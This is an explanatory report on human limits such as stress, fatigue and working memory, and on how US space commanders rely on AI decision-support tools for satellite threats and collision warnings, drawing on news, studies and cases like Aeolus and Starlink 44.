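# Human performance limits and military commanders' reliance on AI decision support in space operations

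## What does a commander in space operations decide, and what does AI contribute?

Military space operations consist of running satellites for communications, navigation, missile warning and reconnaissance, protecting those satellites from interference or attack, and maintaining space domain awareness, which means knowing what objects are in orbit, what they are doing and what they may do next. A commander is responsible for the decisions and bases them on what a staff prepares. In the United States, a growing share of that preparation comes from AI decision support systems, software that assesses a situation or recommends actions which a person then accepts, changes or rejects.

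Rejecting bad advice is the hard part of using the software, because a person first has to notice that the advice is bad. Noticing takes attention, memory and time, which all run short when there is most to decide. How far these limits restrict safe reliance on the software is an open question. Few researchers have studied space commanders directly, so most of the evidence comes from people doing comparable work or from laboratory studies.

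### From an alarm to an order

The US Army's Military Decision Making Process divides a staff's work into seven steps. *The Future of Collaborative Human-Artificial Intelligence Decision-Making for Mission Planning* (2022), a paper from the Army's research laboratory and partner institutions, describes them. The following hypothetical case shows how the steps would work in space. A foreign satellite in geosynchronous orbit, about 36,000 kilometres up, changes course without explanation and begins to approach an American communications satellite.

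The case is invented but plausible. General Stephen Whiting, who heads U.S. Space Command, described a similar one to the Senate in March 2026 (Whiting (2026), in *Fiscal Year 2027 Priorities and Posture of United States Space Command*). He said China sent a satellite named Shijian-25 to that orbit in 2025 and probably used it to dock with and refuel Shijian-21, which he counts among the spacecraft able to target American ones. From a distance, a satellite on its way to make a repair can look much like one on its way to attack.

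In step one, the staff receives the mission, works out how much time it has, and gathers documents and tools. Here that means the predicted moment of closest approach and a record of the foreign satellite's earlier movements. In step two, mission analysis, the staff separates facts from assumptions. It knows that the satellite fired its thrusters, but it would be assuming if it said that the owner means harm or that the satellite has broken down. The staff then proposes a mission statement, perhaps to keep the communications link working without starting a confrontation.

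Steps three to five produce and test courses of action. A course of action is a worked-out option for carrying out a mission, which a staff or a machine presents to the commander. The staff might propose pointing more sensors at the visitor, moving the threatened satellite, shifting its users onto another one, or asking the owner for an explanation. Force may also be an option, because in September 2026 the Secretary of the Air Force announced weapons for use in orbit, according to U.S. Space Force's *SecAF announces on-orbit space control weapons* (2026). The staff drops any option that would take too much time or too many resources. It wargames the rest by playing each one out against the opponent's likely responses, then revises and compares them. Moving the satellite, for instance, burns propellant that nobody can yet routinely replace, and Whiting told the senators that this "psychology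 of scarcity" makes commanders reluctant to manoeuvre at all.

In step six the commander approves one course of action, and in step seven the staff turns it into orders. So the commander mostly chooses among options that other people have framed. It is hard for the commander to choose an option that was left off the list, or to notice in step six an assumption that was made in step two. This is true whether a staff officer or an AI system drew up the list.

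Applying the Army's scheme to space operations needs some care, because it takes days or weeks, and *The Future of Collaborative Human-Artificial Intelligence Decision-Making for Mission Planning* lists slowness and rigid assumptions among its weaknesses. The space version is called the "space tasking cycle". Lt. Col. Collin Greiser, who manages the Space Force's battle management software, told reporters that it involves turning strategy into plans, identifying targets, selecting courses of action and assessing results (SpaceNews, *Space Force awards contracts to Leidos, MapLarge for battle planning software*). The sequence is recognisably the same, but commanders may not have weeks to complete it when a satellite is approaching.

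### What the software does at each step

Bartley Stewart is the data and AI officer of Space Systems Command, the arm of the Space Force that buys its equipment. In Space Systems Command's *The Guardian's Edge*, he says AI should shorten the time a decision takes, reduce the mental load on the person deciding, and make the data more certain. He says any one of these improvements makes the decision better, but that doesn't necessarily follow. A commander who uses the saved time to decide sooner has no more time for checking than before, and data that look more certain give less reason to check.

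The best-known tool for the early steps, in which the staff builds its picture of events, is the Maven Smart System from the software company Palantir. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* explains that it puts intelligence and operations data on a single shared display and lets people confirm or correct the labels that AI has attached to objects. Every US combatant command now uses it, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026). Space Command had built it into its Joint Operations Center by April 2025 (Defense News' *Space Command using experimentation to field high-need capabilities* (2025)). Defense Daily's *USSPACECOM Chief Tout’s Maven’s Role In Space Domain Awareness* reports Whiting saying that it helps manage the "adversary space order of battle", roughly the list of what opponents have in orbit. Yet a year later Whiting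 told the Senate that his command would continue to "experiment" with Maven and use exercises to refine its operational use, so it was evidently not yet a settled part of the command's routine.

In the example, mission analysis has to determine whether the manoeuvre is normal. The Space Force has asked industry to help answer that question through the SDA TAP Lab in Colorado Springs, where companies work on published problems in three-month rounds. *Space Force opens secretive space tracking to commercial firms* (Erwin, 2026) quotes the lab's chief, Maj. Sean Allen, as expecting predictions about intent to come 10 or 100 times faster. Tools that flag threatening behaviour could then also recommend courses of action. Allen's figure is only about speed, and a fast wrong guess about intent could be worse than a slow one. Lt. Gen. Dennis Bythewood, whose command runs day-to-day space operations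 for Whiting, also wants to move from tracking satellites to predicting what they will do. In U.S. Space Forces–Space's *Bythewood* (2026), he counts AI among the means, along with more sensors and commercial data. One vendor, Saber Astronautics, says it already has an AI assistant working on such tasks. Asia Pacific Defence Reporter's *Saber Astronautics deploys AI Digital Guardian* reports that the Space Force initially provided $1.2 million for it.

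Tools for the middle steps, where courses of action are developed, are further from daily use. Most belong to Kronos, a programme that is replacing a mix of older command software. The Kronos suite already serves the National Space Defense Center, which watches for threats to satellites, and the multinational Combined Space Operations Center. In November 2025 the Space Force sought AI decision support to add to the suite (Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Space Force Seeks Innovative New Battle Management, C2 Tools*). The first awards, in April 2026, were small: $1.43 million to Leidos and just under $500,000 to MapLarge for a prototype that processes intelligence (Space Systems Command's *Space Force advances decisive edge in a contested domain*).

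Two awards from the summer of 2026 are for software that comes closer to the commander's own choice. The contractor Raft (2026) announced a prototype in which several AI agents would plan missions, develop courses of action, monitor the chosen one and replan if events depart from it. True Anomaly's Mosaic software would match available resources to missions (Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Space Force adds commercial software capability to Kronos battle management effort*). The companies are describing what they intend to deliver, and they give no test results. ATWOOD is at an earlier stage. It is a proposal for software that would recommend pairings of weapon and target and use physics simulations to help generate courses of action, and it was among eight projects competing for Space Force money in autumn 2026 (ExecutiveGov's *Space Force Weighs 8 AI Projects for Fight Tonight Funding*).

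The institutions around the tools are also unsettled. Aerospace America reported in May 2026 that the TAP Lab, which screens products for Kronos, had gone into a "strategic pause" after March and would not restart before the summer. Planners in a wargame that summer were still weighing two rival concepts of how to run a battle in orbit, according to *Space Force Advances Battle Management Concepts Through Chalkydri IV Wargame* (Vance, 2026).

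U.S. Space Command has tried AI planning tools with its own staff. *USSPACECOM hosts first AI-enabled summit* (U.S. Space Command, 2025) describes a four-day meeting in November 2025 at which more than 70 leaders drafted inputs to the command's 2026 campaign order. Participants chose the doctrine and guidance that went into the systems and worked in four teams with three AI tools, switching tools on the second day to compare results. Staff then verified the output, under the motto "AI generated, human curated". The command was pleased with the number of options this produced, but it published no count of the errors that staff caught or missed. The participants were also planning a year's campaign in a conference setting, where checking a draft is much easier than checking a threat assessment at three in the morning as a satellite approaches.

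### Advice and action

In all these planning tools a person still approves the plan, but other software acts by itself. The difference is usually described as having a human "in" or "on" the loop. A system with a human in the loop does nothing until that person approves, while one with a human on the loop acts unless that person intervenes. If the software proposes moving the communications satellite and waits for a signature, the commander is in the loop. If it will fire the thrusters at 04:10 unless somebody stops it, the commander is on the loop. An inattentive commander therefore delays the manoeuvre in the first case but lets it go ahead in the second.

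The Space Force is moving toward automating some routine work. Seth Whitworth, a senior official for cyber and data, said in February 2025 that there would soon be too many satellites for each to have its own operator, as when he was a lieutenant. He expected one operator with AI help to control several, but cautioned that the service was still discussing which tasks to automate and how far to trust the technology (Air & Space Forces Magazine's *USSF Paused AI Adoption in ’23; Now It’s Looking to Automate Ops*). *Agentic AI* (Armagno and Crider, 2026) goes well beyond routine work and describes software agents that both generate courses of action and carry them out at machine speed. Legal authority remains a constraint. An officer in the Air Force and Space Force's joint AI experiments noted that an air battle manager has no authority to order an effect in space, even if software can plan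 one (U.S. Space Force's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*).

The two prepositions make the boundary look clearer than it is. Raft's prototype is supposed to replan during execution. A commander who approved the original plan has approved the revised one only if the system stops and requests approval again, and each request adds to the decisions the commander must make.

Dave Prakash, who directs AI governance at the consultancy Booz Allen, also raised an economic problem at the event where Whitworth spoke. If operators must use the AI and also do the work manually to double-check it, Air & Space Forces Magazine quotes him as saying, "I'm not actually making any labor savings". He was arguing for trustworthy systems, but his remark also explains why checking is the first task that busy people drop, since the labor savings come from skipping it.

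### Load, stress and misplaced trust

Decision load is the number, difficulty and urgency of the decisions a person must make in a given time, while cognitive workload is the share of a person's limited mental capacity that current tasks take up. Three unexplained approaches in one shift create the same decision load for everyone on duty, but they may take up all of a newcomer's capacity and only part of a veteran's. Software can therefore reduce the workload of each decision and still raise the decision load if it gives the commander more decisions to make.

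Acute stress is the short-term bodily and mental response to a perceived threat or overwhelming demand. Fatigue is reduced alertness and performance caused by sleep loss, time of day or prolonged work on a task. A commander can experience either one without the other.

People can trust a machine's advice too much or too little. Automation bias means following the advice, or relying on the lack of an alarm, when the available evidence shows the machine to be wrong. It produces errors of omission, where the person fails to act because the machine raised no alarm. For example, the software classes the approach as routine station-keeping, and the watch officer does nothing despite contrary tracking data on the next screen. It also produces errors of commission, where the person acts on a wrong recommendation, as when the software classes a drifting, broken satellite as an attacker and the commander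 orders countermeasures despite evidence of the breakdown. Algorithm aversion is the opposite error, rejecting a machine's advice when it is right. Training that reduces one can increase the other, so the goal is calibrated reliance, which means accepting advice as often as its accuracy in the given situation warrants.

### The argument from human limits

In *Technology, Stress and Decision Making in Military Space Operations*, a 2025 article from Italy's Centre for High Defence Studies, D'Urso and Giosafatto argue that the speed and uncertainty of space operations wear on the people who run them. This strain impairs their reasoning, which makes them poor at checking AI. Reliance on AI therefore needs limits, and commanders need training.

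Space operators act on objects thousands of kilometres away, through antennas and networks that can fail, and with too few sensors for a reliable picture. In an interview the article draws on, the commander of the Italian Space Operations Command explained that moving a satellite to another orbit can go wrong because on-board systems break down, an intercontinental network drops out, or specialists are lacking. A rival state may read a botched manoeuvre as a threat and retaliate. If the commander in the example moves the communications satellite, others will have to interpret the movement without an explanation.

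The authors add that this kind of uncertainty is inherently stressful. They concede that space crews usually work in safer conditions than troops in combat. But long exposure to stress, combined with poor sleep and other strains, can cause allostatic overload, the damage that builds up when the body has to keep adapting. In an emergency, the body favours the brain networks that serve survival at the expense of those for higher-order thinking.

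Here the article conflates chronic and acute stress. It names chronic stress as the serious threat, but explains the harm by what happens in an emergency, which is acute stress. The same person can have both, but findings about one are not evidence about the other, and a duty roster that prevents chronic stress may do nothing for acute stress.

The argument depends most on the next link, from impaired thinking to poor checking, but this link has the least support. D'Urso and Giosafatto describe automation bias as well as anchoring, in which the decision-maker fixes on the limited information that the machine has processed and neglects inconvenient reports from the field. They add that time pressure and public scrutiny push people towards leaving things as they are. However, they attribute automation bias to habit and trust in a familiar application, neither of which requires stress. A calm,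 well-rested commander could accept a wrong assessment without checking it because the last two hundred were right. If so, poor checking has at least two separate causes, and rest would address only one of them.

They propose an explicit limit on what people hand over to the machine, but do not say where it should lie. They also want practical training with simulations and wargames, common international standards, and procurement that starts from what commanders need. They are most positive about training, and D'Urso heads the centre's branch for teaching methods and training evaluation. They say training should give personnel more confidence in themselves and in the technology, which should lower stress. But they also blame trust in the technology for automation bias, and they do not address this tension. Confidence helps only if people gain it by learning where the system fails.

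The article is a narrative argument based on an interview, a reading of other people's research, and a handful of cases, including a Patriot missile crew's downing of a British aircraft in 2003. It includes no experiments or measurements of anyone's judgement, with or without AI. Each link in the argument therefore needs its own evidence: measurements of strain in space crews, tests of how stress and fatigue affect judgement, experiments that mix wrong advice with right advice and count how much of the wrong advice people catch, and trials of the proposed training. The links can also fail separately. If space crews turned out to be mostly unstressed, the laboratory findings on stress would still be true but less relevant to them.

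D'Urso and Giosafatto also say it is "not entirely correct" to conclude from such cases that AI itself is the danger. They describe an algorithm as a list of instructions that people have written, and say its output is consistent with those instructions. In their view, whether it becomes an opportunity or a danger depends on the people who build, train and use it. They acknowledge that AI has a "dark side", including its vulnerability to attack and its dependence on good data.

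This answer fits older software better than the systems space commands are now buying. A system that learns from data does not follow rules its designers wrote and can inspect, and its makers may be unable to predict its output in an unfamiliar case. Erwin reports that many of the newest tools to come through the TAP Lab use large language models, and Siamak Hesar, whose company took part there, told her publication's audience that "we are still learning what this technology is capable of." A well-prepared commander could still receive a bad recommendation that nobody foresaw. The point about responsibility still holds, because people choose to field such a system and decide how much to check it. But the commander then has the harder task of catching errors that even the designers did not expect.

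## How fast and how uncertain are space operations?

D'Urso and Giosafatto base their argument on the claim that space operations are fast and uncertain, and that this wears people down. The uncertainty is easy to document, but the speed depends on the decision. A commander may have a few minutes to respond to a missile and a week to respond to a collision warning.

### From minutes to months

An anti-satellite missile is the standard example of a fast threat. A rocket launched from the ground, air or sea releases a "kill vehicle" that guides itself to the satellite, as Secure World Foundation's *U.S. Direct Ascent Anti-Satellite Testing* (2024) explains. China has an operational system of this kind for use against satellites in low orbit, according to the U.S. Space Force's *Space Threat Fact Sheet*. In a 2019 test, an Indian missile hit a satellite about 300 kilometres up. SpaceNews reported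 that American sensors detected the launch and that the U.S. military immediately began notifying satellite operators.

A rough estimate is that those operators had a little over four minutes, the time an object thrown upwards just hard enough to reach 300 kilometres takes to get there. A real missile starts more slowly but may still be climbing fast when it hits, so the true time could be somewhat shorter or longer. A missile aimed at geosynchronous orbit, 120 times higher, would need hours. Four minutes is too short for most staff work, but there is also less to work out. Aerospace Corporation's *Kinetic Physical Attack* notes that sensors can easily detect the launch, which often makes it easy to identify who fired.

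Jamming gives no warning. A jammer drowns out a satellite's signal with radio noise, and receivers can lose the signal as soon as somebody switches the jammer on. The time a commander has to respond depends on how long users can manage without the signal, which might be seconds for a weapon in flight and hours for a routine data transfer. Breaking Defense's *As more nations seek counterspace chops, GPS jamming also rises* (2026) describes the jamming of satellite navigation as "rampant" and reports that 13 nations have or want some means of attacking satellites.

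A close approach by another satellite can take far longer. From April to December 2024, three Chinese satellites repeatedly approached a fourth, sometimes to within a kilometre, according to Space4Peace's *Space Force officer shares intelligence on threats to space systems*. The fourth satellite was also Chinese, so this was presumably practice. A commander whose own satellite was approached this way would have months to gather evidence and consult lawyers. But if a satellite one kilometre away started closing at a metre per second, the commander would have only about 17 minutes to act before it arrived.

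A conjunction is a predicted close approach between two objects in orbit. Most occur because the objects' paths happen to cross rather than because of an attack. In 2019, the European Space Agency learned about a week in advance that its wind-measuring satellite Aeolus might collide with a SpaceX satellite (ESA, 2019).

| Event | Time available | Basis for the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Jamming | None before the signal is lost | Inference from how jamming works; Breaking Defense covers its spread |
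| Missile fired at a satellite 300 km up | About four minutes | Estimate from the altitude in SpaceNews |
| Close approach by another satellite | Months in all, about 17 minutes for the last kilometre | Space4Peace for the months; arithmetic at one metre per second |
| Conjunction warning | About a week | ESA on the Aeolus case |

The argument from speed therefore works for missiles, jamming and the last stage of a hostile approach, but it is much weaker for routine collision warnings. Speed and uncertainty also don't always occur together. A missile is fairly obvious despite its speed, while a satellite that approaches slowly can be hard to interpret. Jamming may be the worst case because it is sudden and its effects are easy to mistake for a fault.

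### Why the picture is unclear

The sensor shortage that D'Urso and Giosafatto describe affects even friendly satellites. In a July filing with the Federal Communications Commission, the US communications regulator, SpaceX (2026) said that after each launch, new satellites are in orbit for between a day and several weeks before they are catalogued by the 19th Space Defense Squadron, which screens orbits for possible collisions.

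Even a catalogued satellite's position tomorrow is uncertain. The squadron relies partly on operators to supply an ephemeris, a table of a satellite's predicted positions, and an estimate of how wrong those positions might be. SpaceX reports that many operators supply neither. Others send predictions that arrive too late to be useful or are impossible, such as a path that falls back to Earth for a satellite in a stable circular orbit. Chinese and Russian operators often share no predictions or contact details. SpaceX has a reason to complain, since it wants the regulator to impose reporting duties on its competitors, but it also deals with more of this data than almost anyone.

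Overconfident error estimates are a subtler problem, because the calculated collision probability depends on them. A common simplified formula is p ≈ (R²/2σ²) × exp(−d²/2σ²), where d is the predicted miss distance, R is the distance between the objects' centres at which they touch, and σ is the typical prediction error, assumed to be the same in every direction.

If the predicted miss is 200 metres and R is 5 metres, a typical error of 100 metres gives a collision probability of about 1 in 6,000. If the operator claims an error of 50 metres, the probability drops to about 1 in 600,000. An error of one kilometre also lowers it, to about 1 in 80,000, even though the operator then knows very little about where the satellites will be. A low probability can mean that the satellites are safe or that the data are poor, and an officer who sees only the final number can't tell which.

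Analysts can calculate the probability of a collision in a conjunction, but nobody can calculate the probability of hostile intent in the same way, because there are so few known attacks to count. D'Urso and Giosafatto add that many space activities have both civilian and military uses, and that gaps in regulation make it harder to tell which use is intended. In CSIS's *What Are the Biggest Space Threats in 2026?*, Victoria Samson of the Secure World Foundation, a research organisation, says that information about events in space "gets classified very quickly". Outside researchers therefore can't easily check how often military analysts guess intent correctly.

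Faults can also look like attacks. A satellite can leave its predicted path because a thruster misfired or because its owner moved it without telling anyone. SpaceX blames unreliable thrusters for some of the bad predictions it receives. Similarly, solar activity, a broken antenna and a jammer can all cut a radio link. If the commander in the earlier example lost contact with the communications satellite just as the foreign one came near, even a correct diagnosis of a broken antenna would be hard to believe.

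### Ten thousand warnings

Operators usually manoeuvre when the collision probability passes a threshold. ESA's was 1 in 10,000 in 2019, and SpaceX still describes that figure as the industry standard in 2026.

Suppose a watch officer ignores 10,000 warnings, each with exactly a 1 in 10,000 chance of a collision. On average, one of them would end in a collision. At two warnings a week, the officer would take about a century to receive that many. After 1,000 ignored warnings, there would still be a 90 per cent chance that no collision had occurred.

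Officers have difficulty learning from collision warnings because those who ignore them almost always get the same result as those who act on them. If an officer moves the satellite and nothing hits it, usually nobody finds out whether anything would have. A warning of a 1 in 10,000 chance may be exactly right, so it isn't a false alarm in the usual sense even when no collision follows. The officer has to keep taking seriously something that will almost certainly not happen, even as repeated experience makes it seem unimportant.

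A manoeuvre burns fuel, which can shorten a satellite's working life, and may put the satellite in the way of something else, as SpacePolicyOnline's *ESA Urges Automated Satellite Collision Avoidance Systems After Aeolus/Starlink Maneuver* points out. In simple terms, a manoeuvre is worth making if the probability of a collision multiplied by its cost is greater than the cost of the manoeuvre. If a collision would cost $500 million, avoiding a 1 in 10,000 risk is worth up to $50,000. Debris from a collision also threatens everyone else's satellites, which should raise that figure. A military commander must also consider any interruption to the satellite's service.

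SpaceX's satellites manoeuvre when the probability of collision exceeds 3 in 10 million, a threshold more than 300 times as sensitive as the industry standard of 1 in 10,000. One good reason is the size of its fleet, since a risk that is reasonable for one satellite can add up to an unacceptable one across thousands. If SpaceX let 200,000 encounters pass, each with a risk just under 1 in 10,000, it could expect about 20 collisions. If each risk were just under 3 in 10 million, the expected number would be about 0.06.

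SpaceX reported that its first-generation satellites made 65,137 manoeuvres and its second-generation satellites made 142,015 between December 2025 and May 2026. That is one every 76 seconds on average, too many for any watch officer to consider each one. *Every SpaceX Starlink satellite has to dodge a collision almost weekly* puts the total for the full year at more than 355,000, over three times the 2024 figure.

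That growth does not directly measure danger. Advanced Television's *Starlink explains real risks of orbital collision* (2025) gives 50,666 manoeuvres for the six months before December 2024 and 144,404 for the next six, but SpaceX had also lowered its threshold for manoeuvring. De Selding warned in *Starlink performed 144,000 collision-avoidance maneuvers between December and May* that this makes it difficult to say how much the orbital environment had changed. The numbers also come from one company's large commercial fleet in low orbit. A commander responsible for a few satellites in geosynchronous orbit would see far fewer warnings but would have the same problem learning from them.

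### Aeolus and Starlink 44

In the Aeolus case, one of these warnings turned into a serious risk. US Air Force data predicted a close approach to Starlink 44 at 11:02 UTC on Monday 2 September 2019. On Wednesday 28 August, with the collision probability rising, ESA contacted the Starlink team, which replied within a day that it had no plan to move. SpaceX later said, in a statement quoted by SpacePolicyOnline, that the probability on 28 August was about 1 in 50,000 and that both sides had agreed no manoeuvre was needed.

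On Thursday evening the collision probability passed ESA's threshold for the first time. ESA prepared a manoeuvre to raise Aeolus by 350 metres, and the estimate kept rising. On Sunday, with the risk at about 1 in 1,000, the team made its final decision and sent the commands. Aeolus fired its thrusters three times on Monday morning, starting 48 minutes before the predicted encounter, and made contact as expected about half an hour after the encounter.

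According to SpaceX's statement, a bug in its on-call paging system kept the Starlink operator from seeing the Air Force's later updates, which eventually put the probability of a collision at 1.69 in 1,000, or about 1 in 590. In Popular Science's *European and SpaceX operators avoided a satellite collision… over email*, a SpaceX spokesperson said that if the operator had seen them, the team would have discussed with ESA which satellite should move.

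ESA was less bothered by the case than you might expect, given how often people cite it as a failure of coordination. Holger Krag, its head of space safety, told Popular Science that only one side needed to act. If both satellites maneuver, they can move into each other's path, so it helped ESA to know that Starlink 44 would not maneuver. Krag also said in ESA's account that nobody was at fault. There was no traffic rule for which satellite should give way, even though Starlink 44 was descending through Aeolus's altitude as part of a test, as GeekWire reported.

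Still, ESA's plan relied on an answer that SpaceX had given when the risk was far lower. ESA took SpaceX's later silence to mean that nothing had changed, but a software fault had caused it. The answer was still correct, partly by luck. If someone at SpaceX had seen the new figures and moved Starlink 44 without replying, ESA would have been trying to avoid a satellite that was no longer on its expected path. The Starlink operator was also relying on silence, because no page had arrived. That resembles an omission error caused by automation bias, except that the operator apparently had no contrary evidence to overlook.

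These accounts contain no evidence that stress or fatigue played a part. The teams had days to decide, and both wanted to avoid a collision. SpaceX has since adopted a better method for satellites passing through its orbits. The other operator is responsible for manoeuvring early on, and SpaceX takes over as the encounter approaches, so SpaceX can still move if the other operator fails to act. But a military commander can't count on such an arrangement with an opponent, who may not publish an orbit or answer an email.

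### The people on watch

Satellites need watching at all hours, so people work shifts. The most direct evidence on how shift work affects military space crews comes from an Air Force Research Laboratory study. *Subjective and Objective Sleep and Mood Outcomes*, by Soltisz, Nicholas and colleagues, followed 39 Space Force shift workers and 50 drone crew members over six months. The drone crews worked standard eight-hour shifts, while the Space Force group alternated between eight-hour and twelve-hour shifts every ten to twelve days. Both groups moved between days, afternoons and nights every 90 days. Participants answered questionnaires, wore a ring that tracked their sleep, and recorded a short voice sample each day for an app that scores "mental fitness".

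The Space Force group reported worsening mental health and growing anger over the six months, and their voice scores fell. Both they and the drone crews took longer to fall asleep and spent more of the night awake. However, the Space Force group's heart rate variability rose, which the researchers interpret as a greater capacity to adapt to stress, while the drone crews' fell.

The findings are also preliminary. The researchers tested more than a dozen outcomes without correcting for the number of tests, so one or two results could be flukes. The drone crews had a higher average rank, and the two groups did different jobs, so the shift pattern may not explain the difference between them. The study didn't measure whether anyone did their job worse. *Strategy Development Pilot Study of Sleep-Restricted Operators Using Small Satellites with Displays* (2018) tested people on a simulated debris-avoidance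 task after short sleep, but it had only eight subjects.

An Air Force survey from when the service still flew the Predator found that 46 per cent of Predator and Reaper pilots reported high operational stress, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The main causes included long hours, frequent shift changes, too few people and the tedium of watching sensor feeds. Satellite crews share several of these conditions, but the 46 per cent figure shouldn't be applied to them because drone crews also watch people and sometimes kill them.

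Space Force health officials are concerned mainly about access to care. In Air Force Medical Service's *Guardian mental health* (2026), Lt. Col. Kieran Dhillon, the Space Force's director of psychological health, says there aren't enough medics to place in its units and its base clinics can't meet demand. He attributes the rise in demand to less stigma and a more health-conscious generation, so it isn't proof that the work has become more stressful. Teams have nevertheless adapted a ground-combat course on acute stress for space crews.

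*Human Factors for Space Operators*, a 2025 paper by Stilwell, Quakenbush and colleagues at the research organisation MITRE and its partners, draws on air traffic control. Like space operators, controllers depend on technology, work around the clock and deal with sharp changes in workload. The paper adopts that profession's view that fatigue is a risk for the organisation to manage, not a personal weakness. It warns about the body's low point between roughly three and five in the morning, and about monotonous or partly automated tasks, which tire people more than their low intensity might suggest. It also warns that people become complacent when they move from doing a task to monitoring a machine that does it.

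The paper illustrates the danger with the January 2025 collision between an airliner and an Army helicopter in the United States. A busy controller had handed responsibility for keeping the aircraft apart to the helicopter pilot, who was relying on information from automated systems. According to the paper, the accident wouldn't have happened if that equipment had worked properly. The paper's question is whether the person on watch is in a fit state to notice such a failure and respond.

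That question matters for space crews too, but the paper doesn't answer it. Stilwell and colleagues measured no space operators and wrote mainly for commercial companies. They say that military culture already ensures that its operators are trained and rested, but they offer no data, and Soltisz and colleagues' sleep results give some reason to doubt the claim. Air traffic control also resembles space operations more in its shift work than in its tempo. An air traffic controller has to keep aircraft apart from minute to minute, while the Aeolus team had a week.

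Limited staffing makes the speed and uncertainty of space operations harder to manage. Gen. Chance Saltzman commanded nearly 15,000 Guardians, as Space Force members are called, when Checkpoints published *Space is no longer a sanctuary*. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the service has considered using civilians or even contractors to help run operations, and is using experimental satellites to test software that automates some crew tasks.

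In GovExec's *As space becomes more crowded, Space Force turns to AI*, Seth Whitworth, the cyber and data official who expected one operator to control several satellites, asked what level of trust would allow a single Guardian to review "10, 20, 1,000" objects. He said he didn't know the number.

The pace of space operations depends less on the number of objects than on how often each one needs attention. SpaceX's second-generation satellites average about 46 avoidance manoeuvres a year each. If a person had to review every manoeuvre, an operator with ten satellites would see about nine a week, and two out of three eight-hour shifts would pass without any. An operator with 1,000 satellites would see one about every 11 minutes. If each review took ten minutes and the cases arrived at random, a new one would arrive before the last was finished more than half the time. The figures for military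 satellites would differ, but the same increase in satellites per operator could take someone from boredom to overload, with little comfortable workload in between.

Pat Biltgen, an AI specialist at Booz Allen, argued at the same event that human monitors could eventually make things less safe. He imagined the lowest-ranked person on duty on Christmas Eve, tired and alone, with too much data and the authority to shut down a vast military network. Booz Allen does AI work for the military, so it has an interest in machines doing more. His scenario is also at least as good an argument for adding a second person to the shift.

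## What do stress, fatigue and time pressure do to judgement?

The junior officer in Biltgen's Christmas Eve scenario is tired and has too much data. D'Urso and Giosafatto would add the stress of being responsible for the outcome. Psychologists have measured how each of these affects people, but mostly in laboratories, with healthy young adults doing short computer tasks. Some of the effects are large, some are surprisingly small, and a few are helpful.

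### How much a person can hold in mind

To check an assessment, a person has to compare it with something else and hold both in working memory, which keeps information available for a short time while it is being used. *The Magical Mystery Four* (Cowan, 2010) puts the central capacity of working memory at three to five meaningful items in young adults. Cowan's earlier work gave an average of about four "chunks". A chunk is anything a person already knows as a unit, so the letters NASA are one chunk for most people and four for someone who has never heard of the agency.

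The estimate that working memory holds four items is disputed. *Modelling Working Memory Capacity* recounts that older research suggested six or seven, and *A balancing act of the brain*, a brain-imaging study, proposes a usual level of four or five with a reserve of up to seven. A watch officer with three unexplained satellite approaches, each with an owner, a distance and a time of closest approach, has nine items to remember, which exceeds all of these estimates.

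In *Working Memory Capacity Limits Memory for Bindings*, Oberauer (2019) gave people word lists of different lengths and then tested them on one word. Longer lists produced more errors, but the wrong answer was usually another word from the same list and rarely one from outside it. People remembered the words but lost track of which belonged where. The watch officer might likewise remember all three distances but attach one to the wrong satellite. This mistake is worse than forgetting a distance, because an officer who has forgotten one will look it up.

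A veteran may see a familiar manoeuvre as one chunk, while a newcomer sees six separate facts. A screen or written log can hold the facts that a person cannot keep in mind. The limit on memory therefore matters most when the situation is unfamiliar and the facts are spread over several displays.

### What acute stress does

*Stress signalling pathways that impair prefrontal cortex structure and function* (Arnsten, 2009) gives a biological reason to expect stress to make checking harder. The prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, supports working memory and helps people ignore distractions and notice their own mistakes. It works best with moderate amounts of the chemical messengers noradrenaline and dopamine. At these levels, noradrenaline strengthens the firing of the neurons that hold a piece of information, and dopamine quietens competing ones. Acute stress releases much more of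 both. The extra noradrenaline acts on a less sensitive type of receptor, which weakens the firing, and the extra dopamine suppresses it too. Attention then goes to whatever is loud, bright or moving, and people fall back on habit.

Much of the detailed evidence comes from monkeys remembering positions on a screen. But Arnsten describes research that began after the Second World War, in which highly skilled pilots had crashed in battle because of mental errors. Those studies found that stress harmed complex, flexible thinking but could improve performance on simple or well-rehearsed tasks.

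Shields, Sazma and Yonelinas (2016), in *The effects of acute stress on core executive functions*, pooled 51 studies with 2,486 participants to estimate how much acute stress affects people's executive functions, the abilities behind planning and deliberate action. Experimenters in these studies stressed some participants, for instance with a public speaking task or painful cold, and compared their test scores with those of an unstressed group.

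The pooled measure, g, is the difference between the two groups' average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. A negative g means stress worsened performance. The last column of the table converts g into a comparison between one stressed and one unstressed person picked at random, assuming scores follow a bell curve.

| Ability | Effect of acute stress (g) | Stressed person does worse in |
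|---|---|---|
| Working memory, all tasks | −0.20 | 56 of 100 pairs |
| Working memory, high load | −0.30 | 58 of 100 pairs |
| Working memory, lower load | −0.05, indistinguishable from zero | 51 of 100 pairs |
| Switching to a new rule | −0.30 | 58 of 100 pairs |
| Ignoring distracting information | −0.21 | 56 of 100 pairs |
| Holding back a habitual response | +0.30 | 42 of 100 pairs |

The last column would show 50 if there were no effect. Arnsten writes that even mild stress can cause a "rapid and dramatic loss" of these abilities, which is hard to reconcile with a shift from 50 to 56. On average, stressed people in a laboratory can still do the task.

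These averages may understate the effect of an emergency, though. Working memory declined more under more severe stressors and in studies that did more to exclude other influences, such as medication. For a high-load task in the best-controlled studies, Shields and colleagues estimate a g of −0.52, which means the stressed person would score lower in about 64 of 100 pairs. The loss was also greater the longer after the stress began that people were tested, so a commander's working memory may not recover as soon as the first alarm is over.

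The result for memory load bears most directly on D'Urso and Giosafatto's argument. Stress did little measurable harm when people had little to remember, but clear harm when they had a lot. A commander might cope well with one approaching satellite but struggle with three under the same stress. The analysis leaves out experiments in which people did two tasks at once, because those mix several abilities. That makes sense statistically, but commanders have to do several things at once.

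In a standard test of rule-switching, people sort cards by a rule that changes during the task, and those who do badly keep using the old one. A watch officer making the same error would keep blaming a broken thruster after the tracking data had stopped fitting that explanation. The evidence that stress impairs rule-switching is thin. It comes from six studies with 280 people, and the plausible range runs from almost no effect to nearly twice the average. *Acute stress imparts a transient benefit to task-switching* reports a brief improvement instead.

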